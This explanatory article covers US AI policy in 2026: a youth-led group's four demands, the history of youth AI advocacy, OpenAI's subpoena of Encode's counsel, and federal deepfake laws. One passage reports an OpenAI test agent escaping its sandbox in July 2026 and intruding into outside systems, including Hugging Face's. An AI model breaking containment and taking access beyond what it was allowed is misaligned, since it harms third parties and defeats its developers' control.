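# The October 2026 demands of a youth-led AI safety group

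## What the group demanded in October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the news outlet Semafor reported that a youth-led AI safety group in the United States had issued demands. *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) listed four goals: the prevention of catastrophic risk, freedom for states to make their own AI laws, protection from digital fakes, and a focus on "design that helps and protects people".

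Semafor's headline and summary give neither the group's name nor the recipients of its demands. The demand to leave state AI laws alone must be meant for the federal government, since only it can make that decision. Congress or state legislatures could act on the other goals, as could the companies themselves in part.

The goals do not identify the group either, because several youth organisations campaigned for similar things that year. Encode AI and Design It For Us both signed a letter to the Senate dated 16 September and published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Young People's Alliance joined a June letter against a bill to override state AI laws, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The October demands are also separate from a letter that a group called Guardrails Action had sent to election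 candidates two weeks earlier. Gold (2026) covered that letter for the same outlet in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*.

The report appeared thirteen days before the midterm elections of 3 November. Congress had passed no law regulating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In September, Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats put forward one legislative idea after another in the weeks before the vote, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. The states had gone much further, introducing more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and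 enacting almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) in *Mapping AI Policy*.

### Preventing catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk that an AI system contributes to mass death or very large damage. Encode's *Our values and priorities* says this could happen through deliberate misuse or loss of human control. In deliberate misuse, a person uses a model to help do harm they could not have done alone, such as building a weapon or disabling a power grid. Loss of control means the system takes harmful actions that its developer did not intend and cannot readily stop.

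A small-scale loss of control occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating an agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) in a sandbox (a computing environment cut off from other systems). The agent used two of the company's models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, to escape the sandbox and break into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later and said that it had intentionally left safeguards off for the test. The damage was far from catastrophic, and the episode is weak evidence about the odds of mass death, but it shows that a developer's containment can fail and that the victim may not be able to tell whose system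 got in.

Within days, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that gave the demand one concrete form. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down.

Other proposals with the same aim call for less or much more. Senator Mark Warner's bill of that month would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, with voluntary incident reporting. The letter ARI published calls for binding safety standards, set by the government rather than the companies, and mandatory independent audits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, introducing bills in September to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has its staff and safety rules in place. "Prevent catastrophic risk" is compatible with all of these proposals,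 so the phrase alone gives little indication of how much regulation the group wants.

Any such law needs a test for which models it covers, and legislators usually base it on the computing power used in training. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Casar's bill generally sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, meaning single arithmetical steps such as additions or multiplications. A developer can count operations before a model is finished but can learn its abilities only by testing it. However, the count is only a proxy for ability. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold begins to miss models it should cover. Casar's bill would have the head of the new department adjust the figure every year.

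### Letting states pass their own laws

In its demand about state laws, the group opposed preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The demand's most concrete target in 2026 was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The draft would have preempted for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would also have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

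The draft shows how two of the group's goals can conflict. A member of Congress who cared only about catastrophic risk might have accepted the bargain because audits and incident reports would then apply nationwide, but one who cared about the states' freedom to legislate would have refused it. Floor preemption avoids this choice by setting a federal minimum that displaces weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in place. In its letter, ARI asks for an arrangement of this type, with a strong federal floor that states have the right to exceed.

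Supporters of a single national rule argue that a patchwork of state laws burdens developers and weakens the country in its competition with China. The June letter against the Obernolte-Trahan draft replies that this patchwork has not appeared, because states have passed few regulatory bills and have deliberately harmonised the ones they passed. Curl and Rozenshtein count almost 150 enacted laws, but they include everything called AI legislation, on subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making systems and rogue AI, so their total cannot show how many laws put conflicting duties on the same developer. The draft's opponents also overstated their case. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress said that it would block state laws against pornographic deepfakes and against chatbots that push minors towards suicide. The clause that Lau and colleagues describe is narrower, and covers laws on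 how companies develop models.

In December 2025 the White House had tried another route. Trump signed an executive order that directed federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants from states that keep them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objecting that "an executive order can't block states". An executive order instructs federal agencies. To displace a state law, the administration still needs an act of Congress, a regulation based on one, or a court ruling, so advocates for state laws put much of their effort into Congress.

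### Protecting people against digital fakes

A digital fake, or deepfake, is an image, video or voice made or altered with AI that passes for a real person. It may be a sexual image of someone who never posed for it, a cloned voice on a scam call, or a video of a candidate saying something they never said. The group's goal, as Gold words it, is not limited to any one of these.

Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material on a mass scale. In January the Senate responded by unanimously passing the DEFIANCE Act, which then went to the House, according to *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The bill would give people depicted in such images a private right of action, meaning they could sue those responsible themselves.

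A right to sue helps only after the harm, and only if the victim can find out who made or spread the image. The law could also protect people earlier, by requiring platforms to take fakes down or developers to build generators that block such images. A requirement on developers would overlap with the group's goal on design.

### Design that protects

Protective design means product features and defaults that a company chooses to prevent harm to users. It differs from content moderation, in which a company removes harmful material after it appears. Much of the argument concerns companion chatbots, which simulate friendship, romance or emotional support, whether a company built them for that or people use them that way.

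Lau and colleagues describe two new California laws from September 2026. SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain parental controls and crisis protocols (set procedures for when a user is in danger), and to undergo outside child safety audits. AB 1709 bars platforms from giving users under 16 autoplay, personalised feeds and other features that the law deems addictive. Neither law specifies which individual posts or replies a company must delete.

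Estimates of how many teenagers such rules would reach vary between surveys, which asked different questions. Common Sense Media, an organisation that studies children's use of media, found in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once and that about one in three had turned to chatbots for social interaction and emotional support (Tulfo and Liu, 2026, *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*). The Pew Research Center estimated that 12%, or roughly 3 million people, use chatbots for advice or emotional support (Fischer, Harrison and Figueroa, 2026, *AI Is Changing Teens’ Lives*).

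Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025) reported that a coalition of child safety, family and consumer groups recommended in November 2025 that minors not use humanlike AI companions. The GUARD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would ban companions that simulate relationships with minors and require chatbots to verify users' ages. The youth-led group's phrase about design that "helps and protects" fits better with making products safer than with banning them, although it does not rule out a ban on the riskiest kinds.

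Fischer and colleagues, who are academics and a high-school student, held interviews and discussions with dozens of teenagers. Most of the teenagers expected bans alone to fail because many of their peers would get around the age checks and might end up with worse tools. They found reminders that a chatbot is an AI easy to ignore, and preferred nudges towards other people or offline activities throughout a conversation. A few dozen participants cannot represent all teenagers, but the companies' experience supports their point about evasion. OpenAI has argued publicly for giving teens access with safeguards such as prompts to take a break and time limits set by parents. Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* points out that these safeguards depend on teenagers entering their real ages and connecting a parent's account, which they have little incentive to do. Several companies therefore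 estimate users' ages from the questions they type.

Such estimates are one form of age assurance, which is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. Bans and defaults that apply only to minors require age assurance, but defaults that apply to every user do not.

### Young users and everyone else

Semafor's headline mentions only young users, but most of the group's demands also concern adults. Weapons built with a model's help and agents that escape their developers threaten people of any age. Preemption determines who may regulate subjects such as hiring and firing by software. Digital fakes harm both adults and children, and sexual images of minors are the gravest case. The demand about design is closest to the headline, but the summary uses "people" there instead of "young users".

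The emphasis on young people matches the politics of the time. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, told Semafor that children's use of AI was "the one place" with fairly strong bipartisan agreement, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the outlet that children's safety was the issue the public cares about most (*Politicians couldn’t keep kids off social media. They’ll try again with AI*). David Sacks, then Trump's top AI adviser, also said that the administration would not use the December 2025 order against state laws on children's online safety.

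For young users, the goal on state laws may matter as much as the one on design, because most chatbot rules are state rules. Tulfo and Liu report that since 2025 lawmakers in 49 states and the District of Columbia have introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and on AI in health care, and that more than half of those states had enacted at least one by June 2026. Congress had not passed the GUARD Act or any of its rivals by then. State officials also rely on older statutes. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law in the week before the group's demands appeared, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. A federal act that overrode state AI laws without an exception for children would cancel many of the new chatbot rules, and whether suits like this one survived would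 depend on its wording.

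## Youth-led groups in American AI policy, 2020 to 2025

The youth organisations that lobby on AI in the United States grew out of older complaints about technology. Encode first campaigned against biased software in courts and policing. The Young People's Alliance and Design It For Us started with social media. All three are youth-led, meaning people in their teens or twenties founded and run them. The groups took up catastrophic risk later, mainly through Encode.

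### Encode's turn to catastrophic risk

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Her first worry was that AI would not be good enough for the jobs people gave it. In a May 2026 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she recalled expecting society to hand more and more decisions to software and to trust the results even when the software was biased or unreliable. Her main example was criminal justice.

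The group, then called Encode Justice, therefore sought limits on how public bodies use AI. Encode says it testified to state legislatures and city councils in favour of restricting facial recognition, wrote seven policy memos for Congress, lobbied in Washington for weeks, and ran AI literacy workshops with a youth organisation in Chicago. Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *AI 2030*, later gave two reasons for such limits. The first is that facial recognition makes more mistakes on darker-skinned faces, and faulty matches had led police to wrongly arrest several Black people. Better software could fix that problem. The second is that police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily can use even an accurate system to patrol them more heavily.

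ChatGPT came out during Revanur's first year at college. She told 80,000 Hours that friends had already tried, without much success, to persuade her to worry about more powerful systems, but using language models every day changed her mind. She used to think that people overestimated AI and now thinks that they underestimate it. The two concerns require different laws: audits and limits on court use for biased sentencing tools, and tests before release for models that could help someone build a weapon.

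Encode Justice's public position had moved by 25 October 2023, the date of its open letter with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), went to eight members of Congress. One recipient was Jay Obernolte, who in 2026 co-wrote the draft that preempted state laws on AI development.

At the time, people who worked on the harms of existing AI systems often saw talk of catastrophe as a distraction, and the letter was partly a response to them. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute rejected what they called a "false choice" between documented harms and potentially catastrophic ones. They called for a federal licensing regime similar to one that Senators Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) had proposed. It would cover general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrow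 AI (systems built for a particular task), with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models.

A single licensing office could do both jobs, so the two organisations were right that one kind of rule need not displace the other. But a small group has limited time, and Encode later had to choose. It now lists its priorities as preventing catastrophe, keeping children and families safe online, and preventing extreme concentrations of power. Its child safety work still addresses present harms, but algorithmic bias, the harm it began with, is no longer one of its main priorities.

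The group issued *AI 2030*, its broadest programme, in May 2024, before an international AI summit in Seoul. Everyone who wrote it was 22 or younger, according to a Washington Post article that Encode republished. *AI 2030* made 22 recommendations on trust and human connection, rights, the economy, autonomous weapons and international cooperation. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed it, as did the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

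Revanur and her co-authors wanted national governments to track the training of the most capable models, require evaluations of them and hold their developers liable for negligence. They also wanted a global authority to set safety standards and monitor the movement of large-scale computing hardware. In an interview that Encode republished, Revanur conceded that such a body would take years to create and meet international resistance.

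### Two groups that began with social media

Design It For Us began as a campaign for California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on online products that children use. A coalition succeeded the campaign in March 2023. Zamaan Qureshi, one of its co-founders, became involved after Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed what the company knew about its products. He said in The Up and Up's *'This is an attempt to protect the next generation'* that lawmakers were trying to understand children's experience of social media without hearing from young people.

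Design codes are laws that require protective design. In *Testimony of Zamaan Qureshi*, Qureshi (2025) explained Vermont's proposed code to a state senate committee. Companies would have to set all privacy settings to their strictest level by default, stop tracking children without notice, and stop using children's data to target them with harmful material. They would not have to change their moderation standards or prevent anyone from searching for content.

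Qureshi argues for regulating design because platforms sell advertising and earn more when users stay longer. Personal data helps their algorithms choose what will keep each user watching, and the extra viewing produces more data. Endless scroll and autoplay are also meant to keep users watching. Deleting every harmful post would not remove the platforms' incentive to use these methods.

He also told the senators that social media had led some young people to depression, eating disorders and suicide attempts. Testimony like his is good evidence of what young campaigners have seen among their friends, but it is not enough to separate a product's effects from other causes.

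In 2023 the coalition published a five-part platform for social media policy. In late May 2024 it released an AI Policy Platform, whose seven principles appear in The Up and Up's *First look*. Several came from the earlier platform, such as the principle that companies bear the responsibility for safety. Others were new, including access to AI in classrooms under clear restrictions and a rule that AI should not replace human skills. Qureshi called the AI platform "complementary" to *AI 2030*, which Design It For Us had signed.

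The coming presidential election explains the timing. Fake robocalls had already imitated President Joe Biden, and Qureshi expected "shallow fakes", changes to a candidate's delivery too slight for viewers to notice. He argued that lawmakers and companies should deal with these, and that young people should not have to detect every fake themselves.

The coalition also worked with Data for Progress, a liberal think tank, to poll voters of all ages on 15 and 16 May 2024. According to The Up and Up, 67% supported safety checks and third-party testing for tools such as Snapchat's chatbot before people use them. Few people object to safety checks in the abstract, so the result is weak evidence of how much delay or expense those voters would accept.

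The Young People's Alliance works on a wider range of issues. Sam Hiner and Mick Tobin, childhood friends from North Carolina, founded it in May 2020 while they were in high school, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Sam Hiner ’25 advocates for young people* (2026). They wrote to politicians about manipulative algorithms and social media addiction, and also about child marriage, road safety and housing. After meeting state legislators, the alliance drafted a bill on social media algorithms. Hiner said the legislators knew children were stuck on their phones but did not understand which design features kept them there. Neither the bill nor similar federal legislation passed.

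The alliance nevertheless grew to 65 campus chapters and 1,800 members, with five full-time employees and more than 70 part-time workers. It worked on AI through its Human-Like Artificial Intelligence Coalition, whose efforts led legislators in several states to introduce bills to protect children who use AI.

### The earlier platforms and the October 2026 demands

The group behind the October 2026 demands may not be any of these three. Comparing its goals with the earlier platforms therefore shows how youth groups' concerns shifted over three years, not how one group revised its programme.

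| October 2026 demand | Design It For Us, social media platform, 2023 | Encode, *AI 2030*, May 2024 | Design It For Us, AI Policy Platform, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent catastrophic risk | Absent | Evaluations of the most advanced models, liability for negligent developers, a global authority | No separate principle; companies responsible for safety in general |
| Let states make their own AI laws | Absent | Absent; recommendations addressed to national governments and companies | Absent |
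| Protect people from digital fakes | Absent | Limits on the spread of deepfakes, labels on AI output, disclosure in political advertising | No separate principle, although election fakes prompted the launch |
| Design that helps and protects people | Company responsibility for safety, safest settings by default, user control, limits on data use | Constant notice that a chatbot is a machine, a right to opt out of embedded AI | Company responsibility for safety, changes to the business model, suitable uses of AI |

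Protective design has the longest history, since it was already the core of the 2023 platform. The demands on digital fakes and catastrophic risk have clear precedents in *AI 2030*. Besides labels, Revanur and her co-authors wanted companies to limit the spread of nonconsensual pornography and other deepfakes, and to be held accountable for preventive measures that people can easily bypass.

The demand about state laws is new to the list. In 2023 and 2024 states had few laws on frontier models to defend, and Encode was asking Congress for a national licensing system. States then passed such laws and members of Congress tried to override them, which gave youth groups laws to defend. In 2026 Encode and Design It For Us both supported a petition urging Representative Lori Trahan not to cosponsor a preemption bill, according to a press release that Encode republished. Design It For Us was already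 working at the state level in 2025, when Qureshi told the Vermont senators that states had to lead because there were no federal standards.

The four demands omit much of the 2024 agenda. *AI 2030* included independent audits for bias, a global fund for retraining workers and a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. The AI Policy Platform included calls for a "meaningful seat at the table" for young people and for rules on AI in classrooms. Four goals in a news summary cannot cover all 22 recommendations, so the omissions are weak evidence that anyone has abandoned these proposals. However, American lawmakers had bills before them in 2026 on the remaining goals, and none on a global authority.

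In *AI 2030*, Revanur and colleagues defended online anonymity as a core right and wanted companies to label synthetic content so that people would not have to prove they were human. The GUARD Act's age checks are hard to reconcile with that position. Gold's wording of the October goals leaves out how the group would resolve this conflict, and that omission could matter for the design demand.

### From student network to professional lobby

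Encode changed its methods along with its aims. In 2024 it had a thousand members under 25. Goldman reports that by October 2025 it relied on three full-time employees, who did not yet include Revanur because she was still at college. Philanthropy pays for much of the work in this field. Groups connected to eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, have funded Encode, and the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund has supported the Young People's Alliance.

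Revanur told 80,000 Hours that unpaid high-school and college students could make a burst of calls to members of Congress, but that the group struggled to turn their effort into political results. She also doubted that she could honestly claim to speak for people whose views on AI were so varied and often half-formed. Encode now works with organisations that have settled positions, and with mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths, and lets them speak for themselves.

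California gives such a group unusual access because outside organisations can cosponsor bills there, and a cosponsor's staff join the legislator carrying the bill in negotiating its text. Encode cosponsored SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and its successor SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. Revanur says SB 53 covers models that companies use only internally mainly because Encode took part in the negotiations. This is a participant's account of her own success, but she acknowledges that opinion in Sacramento had already shifted and that an expert commission convened by Newsom had recommended much of what the bill contained.

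Coalition letters depend on numbers and on unlikely partners. One of Revanur's colleagues runs monthly calls to coordinate hundreds of allies who oppose preemption, including conservative family groups, bereaved mothers and musicians who fear voice cloning. She admits that people with different aims unite more easily against a bill than in support of one. This method suits the fight against preemption because allies can agree that Congress should leave state laws alone without agreeing on which state laws are good. Encode also limits what it will sign. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, checks child-safety bills for their effect on free speech before the group backs them.

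Young campaigners have an advantage when they testify because they can describe products they grew up with. According to Erickson's *Screen Protector*, Arielle Geismar, a university student and co-chair of Design It For Us, told a Maryland Senate committee in February 2024 that she was "terrified". The governor signed the state's design code, the Maryland Kids Code, a few months later. This does not show that her testimony changed any votes, and Design It For Us was not the bill's only supporter.

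Groups can also take part in other people's lawsuits by filing amicus briefs, which give the court arguments from someone outside the case. Encode filed one in early 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, supporting some of Musk's arguments against the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. This brought Encode into a dispute between much richer parties, and OpenAI's lawyers then demanded documents from the group.

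### OpenAI's subpoena of Encode's general counsel

In early August 2025, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53, OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) on Encode and on Calvin personally, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin did not want the dispute to distract from the bill, so he waited until Newsom had signed it and published his account on 10 October.

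Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He wrote that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to its staff, and that OpenAI could have established this by asking only Encode. But OpenAI had also asked him for private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas were routine once an outside group had joined a lawsuit. He said Encode had quickly sided with Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. He also said that OpenAI's law firm had used its normal delivery service, which had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

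Kwon published the document requests to support his account. The blogger thezvi reproduced all nine in *OpenAI #15*, with commentary hostile to the company. Most concern Musk, his companies or his bid for OpenAI, and two of those also cover contacts with the Future of Life Institute, Encode's partner in the 2023 letter. Three requests go well beyond Musk, covering all of Encode's funding sources, all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure, and all documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI.

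Kwon answered that lawyers routinely begin by asking for "all" and then negotiate something narrower. Litigation often works that way, but a request limited to Musk's role in the bill would have met the purpose Kwon gave. The text of the demand therefore supports Calvin's account of its breadth, but it does not establish whether OpenAI meant to frighten its critics.

Encode was one of at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas after criticising OpenAI, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Another was the Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, said that it had no involvement in Musk's case. Kwon responded that the group had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and urged the company to engage more constructively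 with its critics, Goldman reports.

Calvin refused to hand over his private communications, and Kwon later said that the period for gathering evidence had closed. The subpoena did not stop SB 53, but it burdened a very small staff. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the staff had worried about OpenAI reading their texts and about conversations with legislators leaking, and had taken precautions during the final negotiations over the bill. The subpoena also made Encode much better known, because Calvin's posts drew about six million views.

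In a conciliatory public statement at the time, Revanur criticised OpenAI's conduct but accepted that its concern about collusion was reasonable. When her interviewer suggested this looked like appeasement, she answered that Encode would meet the company's lobbyists over every state bill and needed to be able to work with them. By May 2026 she thought relations had improved considerably. OpenAI had by then backed an Illinois bill requiring third-party audits, a change she attributed partly to outside pressure and partly to employees who had begun to object to the company's political work.

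## Laws against digital fakes, 2024 to 2026

The law treats three kinds of digital fake differently: sexual images made without consent, copies of a person's voice or face, and impersonation meant to mislead voters or steal money. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act against the sexual images in 2025. A bill on copying voices and faces had cleared a Senate committee by mid-2026. Federal officials were still considering new rules on impersonation that autumn.

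### What the numbers count

Much of the evidence on sexual fakes counts images or videos, which gives little indication of how many people they depict. A 2019 study cited when the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026 found that 96% of deepfake videos online were nonconsensual pornography, according to IBTimes UK's *Deepfake Lawsuit Rights Strengthened as US Senate Passes Durbin's 'DEFIANCE Act'*. That percentage describes how people used the technology before chatbots could make such images on request, and does not measure the number of victims. Researchers have observed a ninefold increase in such content since 2019 and almost four billion views, but a single victim can account for many videos and views. The media personality Paris Hilton has said that more than 100,000 explicit AI images of her exist.

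None of these figures separates minors from adults. The clearest evidence in 2026 that fakes of children were a real problem came from the misuse of Grok around the turn of the year. Police arrested several people for using the chatbot to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), in some cases after the social network X reported them to the national clearinghouse for such material, according to Masnick (2026), in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*. The arrests show that the abuse happened and that a platform could detect some of it, but not how common it was.

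Other kinds of evidence have limits too. A clearinghouse's count of reports goes up when companies search harder, even if abuse stays level. A survey of teenagers can pick up unreported cases, but thirty pupils asked whether they know a victim may all describe the same one. School cases show how classmates and teachers behave once a fake circulates, but they become known only when someone complains. Estimating how many teenagers have been victims would require a representative survey of their own experiences, and even that would miss victims who never found out.

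### The crime in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in February 2025. The House passed it on 28 April by 409 votes to 2, as Encode reported that day, and Trump signed it on 19 May. Almost every state already had a law against nonconsensual intimate images, according to the National Association of Counties' *TAKE IT DOWN Act signed into law*. The Act made publishing them a federal crime and required platforms to remove them.

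The statute, U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), covers real images and "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. The crime consists of knowingly publishing it online. When the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that:

- the adult did not consent to its publication;
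- the adult had not voluntarily exposed in public, or commercially, what it depicts;
- it does not concern a matter of public interest;
- publication caused harm, or the publisher intended harm.

When the image shows someone under 18, prosecutors must instead prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. Publishing a fake carries up to two years in prison if it shows an adult and up to three if it shows a minor. Threatening to publish one carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a minor. If an image already counts as child pornography under federal law, the publication offences do not apply and prosecutors must use the older statutes.

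The Act's definition of an intimate image leaves out much of what people find degrading. An ordinary swimsuit photo would probably not qualify, according to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026). Many of the Grok images showed people in bikinis, so their makers may have committed no crime under the Act, however realistic the images were.

Someone who makes a fake and keeps it commits no offence under the Act, because the crime is publication. It is less clear whether sending the fake to one friend is a crime, because Congress did not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the word ordinarily means making something known to the public. A court could therefore decide that a single direct message is not publication, although at least one federal court has read publishing more broadly under a different section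 of the same communications law. This matters for teenagers, who may pass an image from phone to phone without posting it publicly.

### The 48-hour removal duty

The other half of the Act applies to platforms, meaning websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry material from users, as well as sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images as part of their business. Email and broadband providers are exempt. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request removal. After receiving a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty and can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

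The Act's criminal provisions refer separately to intimate images and digital forgeries, while its removal provisions mention only intimate images. The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could therefore conclude that platforms need not remove fakes at all. It also gives the better argument that platforms must remove them, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate image. The FTC has treated fakes as covered since the removal duty took effect.

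Suppose a classmate puts a 16-year-old's team photo through a "nudify" app, which turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude, and posts the result on a social media platform. The student finds it on Monday afternoon. She, or a parent she authorises, sends the platform a written request with a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it was posted without her consent, and contact details. She should not need an account, because the FTC told platforms in its *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* that the Act protects people without one. The platform should also give her a tracking number.

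If the platform receives her request at 5 p.m. on Monday, it must remove the image by 5 p.m. on Wednesday. The platform must look for identical copies itself, so she need not report them. A cropped or altered copy may not count as identical, so she might have to send another request. If the image has spread to a second platform, she must make a request there too. By Wednesday other pupils may have saved the image to their phones, and the removal duty does not cover those copies.

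If the image is still up after the deadline, the student can report the platform on the FTC's reporting site. She names the platform, says where the image appears and describes what happened when she asked for its removal. According to FTC guidance, one report can list up to five images on the same platform, a parent can report an image of their child, and anyone else needs permission from the person shown. The agency may then take action against the platform. The Act gives her no right to sue the platform or the classmate. If the classmate is convicted of publishing the image, the court must order restitution.

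The FTC has also asked platforms to take steps that the Act does not require. Chairman Andrew Ferguson told them they should explain any refusal to remove an image, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. He also asked them to consider hashing, which converts an image into a short code that software can compare with later uploads. If platforms shared these codes, the student's single request could help keep the picture off several sites.

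### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC (2026) announced on 19 May that it had begun enforcing the removal duty. The week before, Ferguson had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of it. The agency then sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools because, it said, they appeared to have no process for requesting removal.

As those letters show, the Act does little about the tools themselves. The FTC objected that the companies lacked a removal process, so a company could resolve the complaint by adding a working one, and this Act would not stop it from selling the tool. The letters also don't show how often platforms meet the deadline. On 23 September the FTC was still urging people to report platforms that missed it, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

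### Suing the people who make sexual fakes

Since 2022 a federal law has let people sue over the disclosure of their real intimate images, but courts have not settled whether it covers fakes. The DEFIANCE Act would settle this by letting victims sue anyone who knowingly made a sexually explicit fake of them, shared it, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The defendant must have known that the victim had not consented, or recklessly ignored the fact. These details come from Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks where members of Congress stand on the bill.

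The bill therefore covers people the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not, including a classmate who makes an image but never posts it. Victims could claim either their actual losses plus the defendant's profits or a set sum of $150,000. The set sum would rise to $250,000 if the case also involved sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims could sue up to ten years after discovering the image or turning 18, whichever came later. The 16-year-old in the example could sue until she was 28, and a judge could let her use a pseudonym. She might have trouble collecting the money, since a classmate is unlikely to have $150,000.

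The bill's sponsors say it poses little threat to platforms. Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, said that it did not create a cause of action against technology companies and left Section 230 unchanged, according to Roll Call's *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill* (2026). Section 230 is the 1996 provision that shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had objected to an earlier version in 2024 because she expected a flood of lawsuits against platforms trying in good faith to remove fakes. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, endorsed that version, saying it would have minimal effect on valuable speech. OpenAI has called the current bill smart legislation that the House should pass.

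The DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate, but the House had not voted on it by 2 December. The 2024 version also passed the Senate but never got a House vote. In January Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the House sponsor, described her talks with Speaker Mike Johnson as encouraging. On 17 November she and Hilton were outside the Capitol again to call for a vote (Williams 2026, *Capitol Lens*). The campaign group Fight for the Future, in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, blames the delay on Johnson and warns that supporters will have to start again if the House leaves in December without voting.

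The Senate's unanimous consent means only that no senator objected, so it is weaker evidence of support than a unanimous vote would be. Semblen found clear statements of support from eight of the 533 serving members of Congress, and none of opposition.

### Rights over a voice or face

The NO FAKES Act covers digital fakes whether or not they are sexual. Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026) reports that it would give every individual a federal property right in their voice and visual likeness, which they could license to others and which could last up to 70 years after death. The act would make it unlawful to distribute an unauthorised replica or to offer a product designed primarily to create them. The product rule would apply more readily to a dedicated voice-cloning or nudify service than to a general chatbot such as Grok, which has many other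 uses.

The bill borrows its removal procedure from copyright law. A person who finds a replica asks the platform to take it down, and the poster can send a counter-notice claiming that the removal was a mistake, the person had given permission or an exception applies. If the person who complained does not sue within 14 days, the platform restores the material. Knowingly sending a false counter-notice would cost at least $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice*. Platforms that make no good-faith effort to remove replicas could owe up to $750,000 per work.

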